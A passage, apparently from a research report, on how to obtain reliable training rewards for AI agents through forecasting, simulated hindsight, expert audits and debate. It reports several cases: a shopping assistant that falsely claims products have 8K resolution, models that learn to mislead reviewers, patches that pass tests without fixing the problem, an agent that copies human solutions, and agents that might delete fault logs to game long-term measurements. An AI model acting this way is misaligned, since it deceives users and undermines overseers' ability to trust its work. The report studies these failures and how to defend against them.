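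This score rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The slope of the expected penalty with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. An agent that exaggerates its confidence will receive a larger penalty on average.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on such questions. Working from news headlines the team had collected beforehand, the model matched or beat OpenAI's much larger o1 at forecasting. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes training an agent that does its own searches, using just over 2,100 resolved questions. The agent's calibration, meaning how closely its probabilities match the frequency of events, improved by 30–40%, and it learned to search less. After training, it scored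 0.254 on 265 questions and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, a difference too small to rank the two, but the agent cost only about 5% as much.

With these labels, the agent may find an article written after the event, or may have learned the answer in its original training. *Do Your Own Research* uses several layers of filters to block later articles. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids both problems by asking about events that are still open and giving the reward once they are settled, so the labels are delayed again.

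Outcomes are also noisy labels. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward based only on outcomes gives little information about which of the agent's steps helped, and may teach the agent only to repeat the base rate for similar events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes rewarding agreement with the market's price as well as with the outcome. A price varies less than a single yes-or-no outcome, but an agent trained on prices alone would learn the market's mistakes and struggle to beat it.

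Outcome labels are less scarce for forecasting than for most other tasks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) turns daily news into large numbers of questions, not all of them yes-or-no.

This works because an election has the same result whatever the agent predicted. But a research plan that an agent has just written has no outcome yet, because nobody has carried it out. Si and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how past projects turned out and using it to score new plans. That model would be another grader, and an agent trained on its scores could learn to exploit its errors.

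### Simulated hindsight

Another option is to simulate what happens next and then ask for a judgment. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with AI shopping assistants in *RLHS*. For example, a customer might want a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see which of three models have it, but the customer has to ask.

An assistant trained on ratings given straight after the conversation learned to falsely claim that televisions had 8K resolution. Its ratings rose while customers ended up with worse purchases. In an alternative method, a language model simulated the customer's choice and showed whether the product met the requirement before giving a rating.

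The team then had 200 people use the two kinds of assistant. The benefit score in the table is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
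| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have missed the difference. An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes about the product, which the assistant can change. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said about the product, so a false claim about resolution does not improve it.

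Liang and colleagues argue that this advantage survives even if the simulation contains mistakes, because the assistant's words can't influence those mistakes. The assistant could still learn to steer customers towards products that the simulation overrates. There is little room for this in the shop, because a table lists every product's features. A model simulating the six-month research plan would have to guess what the experiments will find, and the experts in Si and colleagues' study were bad at this. Liang and colleagues accept that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

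### What users write next

Some outcomes arrive within minutes. A programmer who asks an AI assistant for a change usually tries the result, and the next message often shows whether it worked. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team used such messages as labels, taking them from the normal work of senior engineers at its own company. A message such as "no, revert it" counts as a rejection, and rephrasing the same request may count as one too. Accepting the result and moving on to a new requirement can count as approval.

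An AI judge read 535,737 exchanges and classified each message. Of the messages after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Under a quarter of the exchanges therefore contained a usable verdict, but the engineers didn't have to do any extra work for it. The judge also recorded whether each complaint was fair, since users sometimes reject work that followed their instructions.

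The team trained one model to imitate the assistant's side of these conversations, and another to move towards replies that users had approved and away from those they had rejected. On the repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the model trained on approvals and rejections solved 59.8% and the imitation model solved 54.2%. On an internal set of tasks, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%. Leaving the rejected replies out of its training made the imitation model worse, because those replies still contained much useful material.

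The Qwen team regards users as the most faithful verifiers, which is plausible when they can run the code. But a user's next message can reflect only what they have noticed by then. If the database slowly corrupts its files, the user may have moved on to a new request long before any data goes missing, and the judge may record approval. Training on early satisfaction can go wrong, as it did with Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants. The Qwen team trained on recorded conversations, so the model had no chance to learn new ways of pleasing the user during training, but repeated rounds with fresh conversations would give it that chance.

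### Rewarding now and correcting later

A developer can also give a provisional reward immediately and revise it as evidence comes in. In the opening example, six of the eight databases passed, and each of those six had a weight of +0.25. Suppose the developer finds after a month of use that two of the six are hollow. The average reward falls to 0.5, so those two should have had a weight of −0.5, and the developer can apply the difference, −0.75, as a correction. The four sound databases that passed should have had +0.5, so each gets another +0.25.

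Training never has to pause, but the correction arrives late. After a month of further updates, the agent may have stopped writing such databases, and the correction will then do little. Or the agent may have developed new habits that build on the mistake. The developer could go back to a saved copy of the model and repeat the month's training with the corrected rewards, which would take another month of computing. Using the late evidence to repair the grader, so that it fails the next hollow database at once, may cost less. None of these methods reduces the noise in the outcomes, and correcting an accurate reward because of an unlucky outcome will make it worse.

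### A chain of short forecasts

In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes splitting a long wait into short ones for AIs that pursue only near-term rewards. If asked directly about an event six months away, such an AI may give whatever answer looks convincing today. Under the proposal, the developer asks it each month to predict its next month's forecast, then rewards it according to how well the two match when that forecast arrives. Only the last forecast is scored against the event itself.

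For the research project, let Y be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let F₀ to F₅ be the forecasts at the start and after each of the first five months. Eₜ means the expected value given everything known in month t. Under a squared penalty like the Brier score, the best forecast of any number is its expected value. The forecaster in month 5 therefore answers F₅ = E₅[Y], and the one in month 4 answers

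F₄ = E₄[F₅] = E₄[E₅[Y]] = E₄[Y]

The last step holds because each forecaster knows everything the previous one knew. The average of the beliefs one might hold next month, weighted by how likely each is, must equal what one believes now. Applying the same step back to the first forecast gives F₀ = E₀[Y], so the whole chain is unbiased if the forecasts are calibrated.

Suppose that in month 4 a project has a 60% chance of a promising interim result, which would raise the next forecast to 80%, and a 40% chance of a poor one, which would lower it to 30%. The right forecast in month 4 is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which is also the project's chance of success. The project may still fail even though this forecast is right on average.

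The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, an established reinforcement learning technique that trains each estimate to match the next one. A comment under *higher order forecasts*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests something similar for human prediction markets about distant years such as 2050, where people have little incentive to bet because payment is so far off.

The chain of forecasts can fail in several ways. If each forecaster reports a probability 3 points higher than it expects the next one to report, six forecasts add 18 points, and a project with a 60% chance of success appears to have 78%. Arun expects training to correct this, because each forecaster's error shows up a month later. But without a trustworthy final outcome, the forecasters could agree on any number and still earn full reward. An AI that doubts the developer will score it this way also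 has no reason to follow the scheme.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. If the research group reads a forecast of failure and cuts the project's funding, the forecast may come true for that reason alone. Arun warns that the answers become much less reliable if a developer trains another AI to make them as favourable as possible. This seriously limits the use of the chain to reward research plans, because an agent trained this way may learn to write plans whose measured results look good.

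### Agents that care about distant measurements

In an essay for Redwood Research, Mallen mentions chained forecasts as a possible way to get better work from AIs that pursue only what somebody measures. He also warns against relying heavily on long-term rewards. An agent that cares only about today's score has little reason to interfere with next year's events. If its reward depends on the contents of a database's fault log a year later, training may favour an agent that cares about the log and about who controls it. Such an agent could delete entries, or write a database that stops recording faults.

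Mallen expects that gaming long-term measurements could do more damage than gaming immediate ones. An agent that cares about the distant future may also respond to promises from outsiders who might later control its rewards. He therefore recommends that long-term incentives make up less than half of the total.

This argument gives a reason to prefer the chain to later corrections, although no experiment described here has tested it on delayed rewards. In the chain, each forecaster gets its reward within a month, and nothing that happens afterward affects that reward. With later corrections, an agent benefits from anything that keeps its record clean until the last revision. A developer could also exclude late outcomes from the reward, as with hidden tests, and use them only to measure the grader's errors.

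### Whether bad work gets found out

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in an essay that the difficulty of evaluating alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) could limit how much of it AI can take over. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train AI on that judgment and see whether their changes help. He is fairly optimistic about research that people can test with experiments or formal methods. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it.

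Critics object that people discover most bad work sooner or later. Users notice when code written only to pass its tests doesn't do its job, and a company with a poor head of marketing eventually sees that it has few new customers. On this view, people only need to judge work in advance in exceptional cases. These include bridges, which may fail years later and kill people, and alignment research, since nobody could penalise an AI after it had seized control.

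Carlsmith answers that long-term results are hard to train on because they are slow to arrive and few in number. The critics reply that a capable agent may not need many. People reached the moon without practising on earlier moon landings. An owner could give an AI some money and promise it a reward for building a profitable business, payable only after a year of checks for fraud. If the reward motivates the AI and it can already make long plans, it may not need to train on thousands of finished businesses.

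The calculations above support Carlsmith's view about training. It is easy to notice that one database has failed, but it may take thousands of cases to learn from outcomes which of two similar agents builds better databases. The critics' proposal avoids needing so many cases only by relying on an agent that already plans well and wants a distant reward, which is the kind of agent Mallen warns about.

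The critics are more convincing about the database than about the research plan. A user whose query fails has good reason to complain. If an agent proposes a dull but workable project, though, the group will spend six months on it and publish a respectable result. Nobody will notice a failure, because nobody will see the better project the group could have run instead.

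## Review by human experts

Experts can judge work that has no tests, and they take hours, whereas real-world outcomes take months. An expert in the field may also recognise a dull six-month project before anyone starts it, and suggest a better one. But experts' time is expensive, and two experts often disagree about the same work.

### What an audit involves

The cheapest kind of human label is a quick preference rating. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request and picks the better of two AI models' answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that such raters are often untrained and may spend only a minute or so on each judgment. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people approve of.) A preference also doesn't show whether either answer is good, because a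 rater can prefer one answer even when both are bad.

In an audit, an expert tries to find out what the agent actually achieved. For the small database, this means reading the code, running the program on queries the expert chooses, and reading the log of the agent's commands. Each of these checks can expose a fault that the others miss. Reading the code would reveal a table of stored answers, while running the program would reveal that it fails on combined queries. If the agent copied a published solution, the code may be excellent and run perfectly, and the expert can discover the copying only from the log.

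Someone auditing the research plan has less to run, but can recompute the sample sizes and repeat any analysis of pilot data. They may also find in the log that the agent considered an important experiment but left it out of the plan.

### Pay and hours

Most public figures on pay are advertised rates, and nobody knows how closely actual pay matches them. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* and its companion page *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) collect adverts from platforms that hire people to train and grade AI models. The site may earn a commission when a reader signs up with a platform. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats rates that Bloomberg found in recruiters' adverts.

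| Work | Advertised hourly rate, late 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating code | $35 to $140, median $60 | AITraining.jobs |
| Mathematics and science (open to US residents) | Median $90 | AITraining.jobs |
| Law, medicine and finance (open to US residents) | $24 to $300, depending on the platform | AITraining.jobs |
| Software engineering | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
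| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |

The range for law, medicine and finance runs from the lowest platform median to the highest. The highest is more than twelve times the lowest, probably because the jobs differ as well as the employers, so a developer can't infer much about a reviewer's skill from the field alone. Mercor, one of the largest platforms, claims on its website to pay an average of $86 an hour (Fortune, 2026).

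The best figures on grading time come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or building a financial spreadsheet. An expert seeing a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average to grade a piece of work, about a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional took to do the task.

At the median wages for each occupation, a review cost $86 and doing the work itself cost $361. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that these wages are probably too low for their experts, who had worked in their fields for 14 years on average. A 109-minute review would cost $182 at $100 an hour, and $727 at the $400 an hour advertised for civil rights lawyers. The $150 per label used in the earlier cost calculation is therefore a reasonable price for reviewing a day's professional work in many fields, but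 too low in some. None of these figures includes what a platform charges the developer on top of the reviewer's pay.

### Patches that pass their tests

Software is a good place to see what expert review adds to tests, because both can be applied to the same work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the tests those developers had written, and it passed all of them in 38% of its attempts.

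METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, each at a different task, to judge whether the project could merge the patch (accept it into its main code) without substantial further work. They concluded that it could not in any of the 15 cases, including four in which the patch had passed every test.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
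| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

As expected, patches that passed the tests were more likely to have a working core function, but they were about as likely as the others to have the remaining problems. Only four patches passed, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four ready, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

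A developer wouldn't need an expert for everything in the table. Many projects already run programs that check formatting, and a developer could add one to the grader. Judging whether documentation helps a reader is harder to automate. The reviewers also checked the passing attempts for signs of cheating and found several in which the agent had looked up the human solution on GitHub, the website that hosts the projects. METR excluded those attempts from its results.

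For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four people to review patches to software projects they maintained. ("PRs" are pull requests, the form in which programmers submit patches.) The four reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them which patches came from an AI. They worked on GitHub as they normally would, decided whether to accept each patch or ask for changes, and gave their main reason.

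The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

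The maintainers sorted their reasons into failure to fix the problem, damage to other parts of the code, and poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions. They often found that patches from the oldest models passed the tests but did not fix the problem. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

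METR warns against reading this result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments and revise the patch. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and newer models may write cleaner code. But a grader in training usually scores a single attempt too, so the study's comparison is close to the one an AI developer needs.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests can also reject valid work, because programmers write them to check one particular change. METR had the maintainers look at 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of the tasks. The 31 patches were not a random sample.

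### Whether one maintainer's verdict is a strong label

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so if the original decisions to merge were right, they wrongly rejected about a third of good patches. Some of these rejections may not be mistakes, since the projects' standards may have changed and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. They rated 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

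Suppose a maintainer wrongly rejects 32% of good patches and never accepts a bad one. If 50 of 100 patches that pass the tests deserve merging, the tests mislabel 50 patches and the maintainer mislabels about 16, so the maintainer's labels are much more accurate. If the agent then improves and 90 of the 100 deserve merging, the tests mislabel 10 and the maintainer about 29. Replacing the tests' labels with the maintainer's would then nearly triple the number of wrong rewards.

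The two are equally accurate when about 24% of the passing patches are bad. Once an agent improves enough that the share falls below this level, a developer needs more consistent reviewers or several reviewers per patch, even though the maintainer reviews just as well as before.

METR's adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they wrongly accept 10% of bad patches, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% has produced (34 − 10) / (68 − 10) = 41% good patches, not 50%. METR could not measure how often maintainers accept bad patches, because it had human patches known to be good but none known to be bad.

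Whether a patch succeeds also depends on what the designers want. An ugly patch that fixes the problem is a success if they only want a working program, but a failure if other people have to maintain that program for ten years. Before paying for audits, a developer has to tell the reviewers which outcome to judge. Otherwise some of the disagreement between the tests and the experts will be about the goal.

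### How GDPval's experts graded

Few occupations have anything like a test suite, so GDPval depends on experts for its main results. For 220 of its tasks, graders from the relevant occupation saw the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, one of them by a human professional. The graders also had to justify their choices in writing. They could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, for example because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

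OpenAI collected three pieces of work from each model on each task, and three experts graded each piece. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour. If every comparison had cost the full $86, grading one model would have cost about $170,000.

To measure how often two experts agreed, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score H, which was 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Then

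agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

for pairs of experts who graded the same piece. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time by this measure. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the gap between the two scores is larger than it looks. The experts scored 21 points above 50%, and the automatic grader scored 16 points above it.

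Another way to compare them is to estimate how often each is wrong. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that all errors are independent. If an expert errs at rate e and the automatic grader at rate a, then

two experts disagree on 2e(1 − e) = 29%, which gives e ≈ 18%

an expert and the grader disagree on e(1 − a) + a(1 − e) = 34%, which gives a ≈ 25%

On these assumptions, the automatic grader makes about 40% more errors than an expert. The true gap could be larger. OpenAI trained the grader to judge as experts do, so the two may make the same mistakes, which would count as agreement. The grader also did worse on work from OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for instance because they required internet access or a programming language it could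 not run.

An expert error rate of 18% is two to three times the 6% to 9% estimated earlier for people who judged whether an agent had completed a computer task. Part of the difference is probably because choosing the better of two sales presentations depends partly on taste, while whether an agent booked the right flight is a matter of fact.

OpenAI also took GPT-5's pieces that had lost to the human version and asked other experts how bad they were. The experts judged the AI's work better than the human version in about 23% of the new ratings, usable but weaker in nearly half, and unfit for use in 29%. That 29% includes the 3% of ratings in which they called the work catastrophic, for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Training on the original verdicts would have penalised all of these pieces equally, because a preference verdict doesn't record how bad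 the losing piece was.

### What extra reviewers buy

A developer can ask several experts and take the majority verdict. If each errs independently at rate e, three of them reach the wrong majority when exactly two err or all three do:

error of three = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

With e at 18%, this comes to about 8%. The table extends the calculation to larger panels, with each review costing $182. The last column drops the assumption that experts err independently on every item. In that column, all the experts make the same mistake on 10% of the items, perhaps because the one serious fault is in a file nobody opens. On the other 90%, they err independently at a rate of 20%.

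| Experts per item | Cost | Wrong verdicts if errors are independent | Wrong verdicts if experts share errors on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 | 18% | 28% |
| 3 | $550 | 8% | 19% |
| 5 | $910 | 4% | 15% |
| 7 | $1,270 | 2% | 13% |

A developer can make the label as reliable as the budget allows if the experts' errors are independent. When experts share errors, no panel gets the error rate below 10%, and expanding from five experts to seven costs another $360 per item and lowers the error rate by about two percentage points.

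In both columns, two experts would agree 71% of the time, so a developer cannot tell from the agreement rate alone which column applies. To find out, the developer has to give the panel some items with known outcomes, such as planted faults.

A developer can get the majority verdict of three experts for less money by calling in the third only when the first two disagree, since a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. If the first two agree 71% of the time, this takes an average of 2.29 reviews per item and costs about $420 instead of $550.

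Some disagreement among experts reflects differences in taste rather than error. If 82% of experts prefer one version of a presentation and 18% prefer the other, two chosen at random will agree about 71% of the time. A larger panel measures the majority's preference more precisely, but no label here can match a randomly chosen expert more than 82% of the time. The developer can raise this limit only by asking a more definite question, such as whether the presentation contains a false number.

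### The misled-evaluators study and its critics

Shared errors are most dangerous when training produces them. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to mislead its reviewers without anyone intending it. They used models that were small even for the time and two tasks with known answers. In one, the model answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote short programs.

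For the story questions, the training grader was a reward model. The team trained one version on people's judgments of similar answers and a more general version on Chatbot Arena ratings. For the programs, the grader was the two easiest tests for each problem, because the reviewers relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, 35 paid reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments.

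| | Story questions, specialised grader | Story questions, general grader | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in reviewers' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. On the story questions, the trained models gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to follow, so the reviewers resorted to testing it. Some wrong programs passed every test a reviewer wrote. The reviewers spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones but still made more mistakes.

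Adding reviewers would have helped less than it seems. Different people's ratings of the same program had a correlation of 0.63, but the correlation between ratings and correctness was only 0.49. If the reviewers had shared only some ability to recognise a correct program, their ratings would have correlated at about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The rest of the correlation must come from something else they shared, such as the habit of trying only simple inputs.

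Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work, found problems in its code, and published a re-examination in 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

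They then repeated the training for the story questions with the general grader. This time they gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original's had stayed near 50%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged the dense code that confused the reviewers.

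Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they kept the newer model and removed the text again, the reward hacking did not return, even though accuracy stayed close to chance. The change of model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference. The researchers lacked the computing budget to separate these causes.

Wen and colleagues defended their design in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that many companies cut long texts to save computing, and that a reward model without the story represents a person who has no time to check a long document. This fairly describes some human review, but it is a weaker defence of the study's claim about standard training, because a developer who noticed that the reward model was missing the story would normally fix that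 first.

After the critique, the study no longer gives a good estimate of how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. They also did not repeat the study with human reviewers. Motivated students with ten minutes each still approved nearly half of the wrong programs, whatever caused the models to write misleading ones. That is a reason to distrust short reviews as strong labels and to measure reviewers' errors again after each round of training.

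An audit of the kind described at the start would probably have caught many of these programs, but it would have taken longer than ten minutes. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues used panels of three to five people with no time limit to establish the correct answers.

### Where few people can judge the work

Many reviewers are available for common professional work. Around 30,000 people from many fields, including lawyers, doctors and cooks, work for Mercor by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Fortune reported that, according to Mercor's website, they are paid a total of about $2 million a day.

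Even this much expert labor is small compared with what a training run would require. At $86 an hour, $2 million buys about 23,000 hours, enough for about 12,800 reviews of 109 minutes each. The training run priced earlier, with 300 steps of 32,768 outputs each, would produce 9.8 million outputs, and Mercor's whole workforce would need more than two years to review them. Experts can therefore label only a sample, and developers usually have to train a model on that sample to label the rest.

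To screen experts for GDPval, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation, a strong record, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set. OpenAI and METR both relied on other experts to check the quality of the experts' work. OpenAI's researchers initially read every task themselves to find the people who did the best work, then promoted them to review others. METR paid its maintainers a bonus when their peers rated their reviews highly.

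That assumption begins to fail with specialised work. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 well-known projects, and METR reached maintainers at three of them by emailing strangers. Two of those three projects had only one reviewer each, so METR could not take a majority vote on their patches.

Paying more might persuade a few more maintainers to take part, but it can't quickly increase the number of people with years of experience on a project. Suppose a developer finds four such people, each available ten hours a week, and a thorough audit takes an hour. They can label 40 patches a week, so 1,000 labels take 25 weeks. If three of them review every patch, the same labels take 75 weeks, and the developer will have replaced the agent several times by then. Expert labels for rare skills can therefore take as long to obtain as real-world outcomes, and training on labels from so few people may also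 teach the agent their personal preferences.

Even fewer experts check work at the frontier of research. Five physicists spent weeks on the definitions in OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, and Buzzard knew of nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

A developer can draw on more reviewers by dividing an audit into parts. For the six-month research plan, a statistician from another field can check the sample sizes and an accountant can check the budget, and an AI assistant may help either of them work faster or notice more. But only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the central question is worth six months of work. The few people who qualify have probably read the same papers and share the same beliefs about what will work, and they may also be the group's collaborators or rivals. In Si and colleagues' study, experts' opinions of research ideas barely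 predicted how the finished projects would score. If assumptions common to their field misled those experts, asking three more of them would have made the verdict more confident but not much more accurate.

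## Debate and other AI-assisted judgement

An expert who reviews an agent's work alone has to find the faults before judging them, and in a long program or plan this search can take most of the time. Many proposed scalable oversight methods use AI systems for the search and leave a person with a question small enough to answer well.

### From a long program to one small question

The simplest helper is a critic, a model that reads the work and reports a likely fault. If the agent's database has 20,000 lines of code, a critic might report that it fails on a particular query that combines features. The reviewer can run that query in a minute without reading any code. If the query fails, the reviewer has found a fault. Otherwise they have learned little, since the database may have other faults.

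In a debate, a second AI system can answer the critic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and an opposing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The opponent disputes a step that calls a library function. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. A person can then settle the debate by checking which version is installed. The winner gets the reward, so each model has a reason to look for the weakest point in the other's argument.

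Recursive decomposition narrows the dispute. Suppose the agent claims that a calculation of a million steps gives a certain answer. It states the intermediate result at the halfway point. If the answer is wrong, at least one half contains an error, so the opponent chooses a half to dispute. The agent then states the result in the middle of that half, and so on. Because 2²⁰ is just over a million, only one step remains after 20 rounds, and the person checks it.

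### How often the person has to decide

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a debate can require little human judgement. They had in mind documents such as contracts. An expert would have to read an entire contract to produce one training label, because even a misplaced comma can matter, and such errors have cost companies and governments millions.

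In the simplest version of doubly efficient debate, one debater writes out the whole argument, and the other either accepts it or points to a step that it considers wrong. The person decides only whether that step is correct, so the number of human judgments per debate doesn't depend on the argument's length. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it also limits the honest debater's work. That debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

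The result depends on a careful person with enough time being able to check the whole argument, so the debaters have to spell out every step. The debaters must also predict accurately how people would judge each step, and the person must judge the disputed step correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

A later paper counts how much of the debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that for a calculation with s elementary operations, the judge needs at most

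log₂(s) + 3 bits

For a calculation of a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the operation the opponent disputes, and the other three are that operation's output and its two inputs. Doubling the number of operations adds one bit. This result assumes debaters with unlimited ability and a judge who applies fixed rules.

Checking a small number of bits can still take a long time. One logical operation takes seconds to check, but if the disputed step in a research plan is the claim that the control group is adequate, a statistician may need a day to decide whether it is.

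### When people disagree about the step

People often disagree about such steps, so the 2023 paper also covers judgments that vary from person to person. One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A debater excludes a study as flawed and estimates that 75% of people would agree. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the question, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

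The cost now depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to individual judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K, defined so that

change in the probability of the conclusion ≤ K × largest change in the probability of any one judgment

The number of human judgments per debate grows with K², so it stays fixed if K stays fixed as arguments get longer. But if a contract is sound only when all of its 10,000 clauses are sound, small doubts about each clause can add up, and K can approach 10,000. K² would then be close to 100 million, and the debate would require far more judgments than reading the contract. The method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 for this contract.

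Even a fixed cost can be large. With K at 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments of a single step. The proof holds as long as this number doesn't grow with the argument, and a developer who accepts a weaker guarantee can use far fewer judgments. About 290 raters are enough to measure a 75% share to within 5 percentage points. At five minutes each and $100 an hour, they would cost about $2,400, or 16 times as much as the $150 expert review used in earlier calculations. A debate over a question that divides people is therefore worth its cost only if the work is very long, or if the developer accepts a noisier label from a few raters.

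### A flaw that neither side can find

The opponent in these debates has to find the faulty step. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument whose flaw is too hard to locate, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a debater claims that 91 is prime. The debater only needs to show that no number from 2 to 9 divides 91, and splits this claim into four parts covering 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9. The opponent disputes the third part because 7 × 13 = 91, which the judge can confirm immediately.

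Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If it challenges one at random, it will probably pick a true claim and lose.

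The problem also arose outside number theory, in earlier experiments with debate. An agent could defend a faulty database by splitting its argument into hundreds of claims about individual functions, when neither side can find the function that fails. The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by requiring a full argument that people could check, but does not solve it for arguments that the debaters only outline. For a program, a full argument means documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism.

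### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, one debater, the prover, divides its claim into a few smaller ones. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. That claim becomes the subject of the next round. After the last round, a person judges a single small claim. The prover receives a larger reward for exposing larger errors in the estimates, but only if it names the direction correctly.

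For the 600-digit number, the estimator can rate the number as almost certainly not prime and give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't identify the range that contains a factor either, so it will usually choose one that doesn't, where the estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If it splits that range into ten in the same way, the next error will be about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, and the estimator's original judgement still holds.

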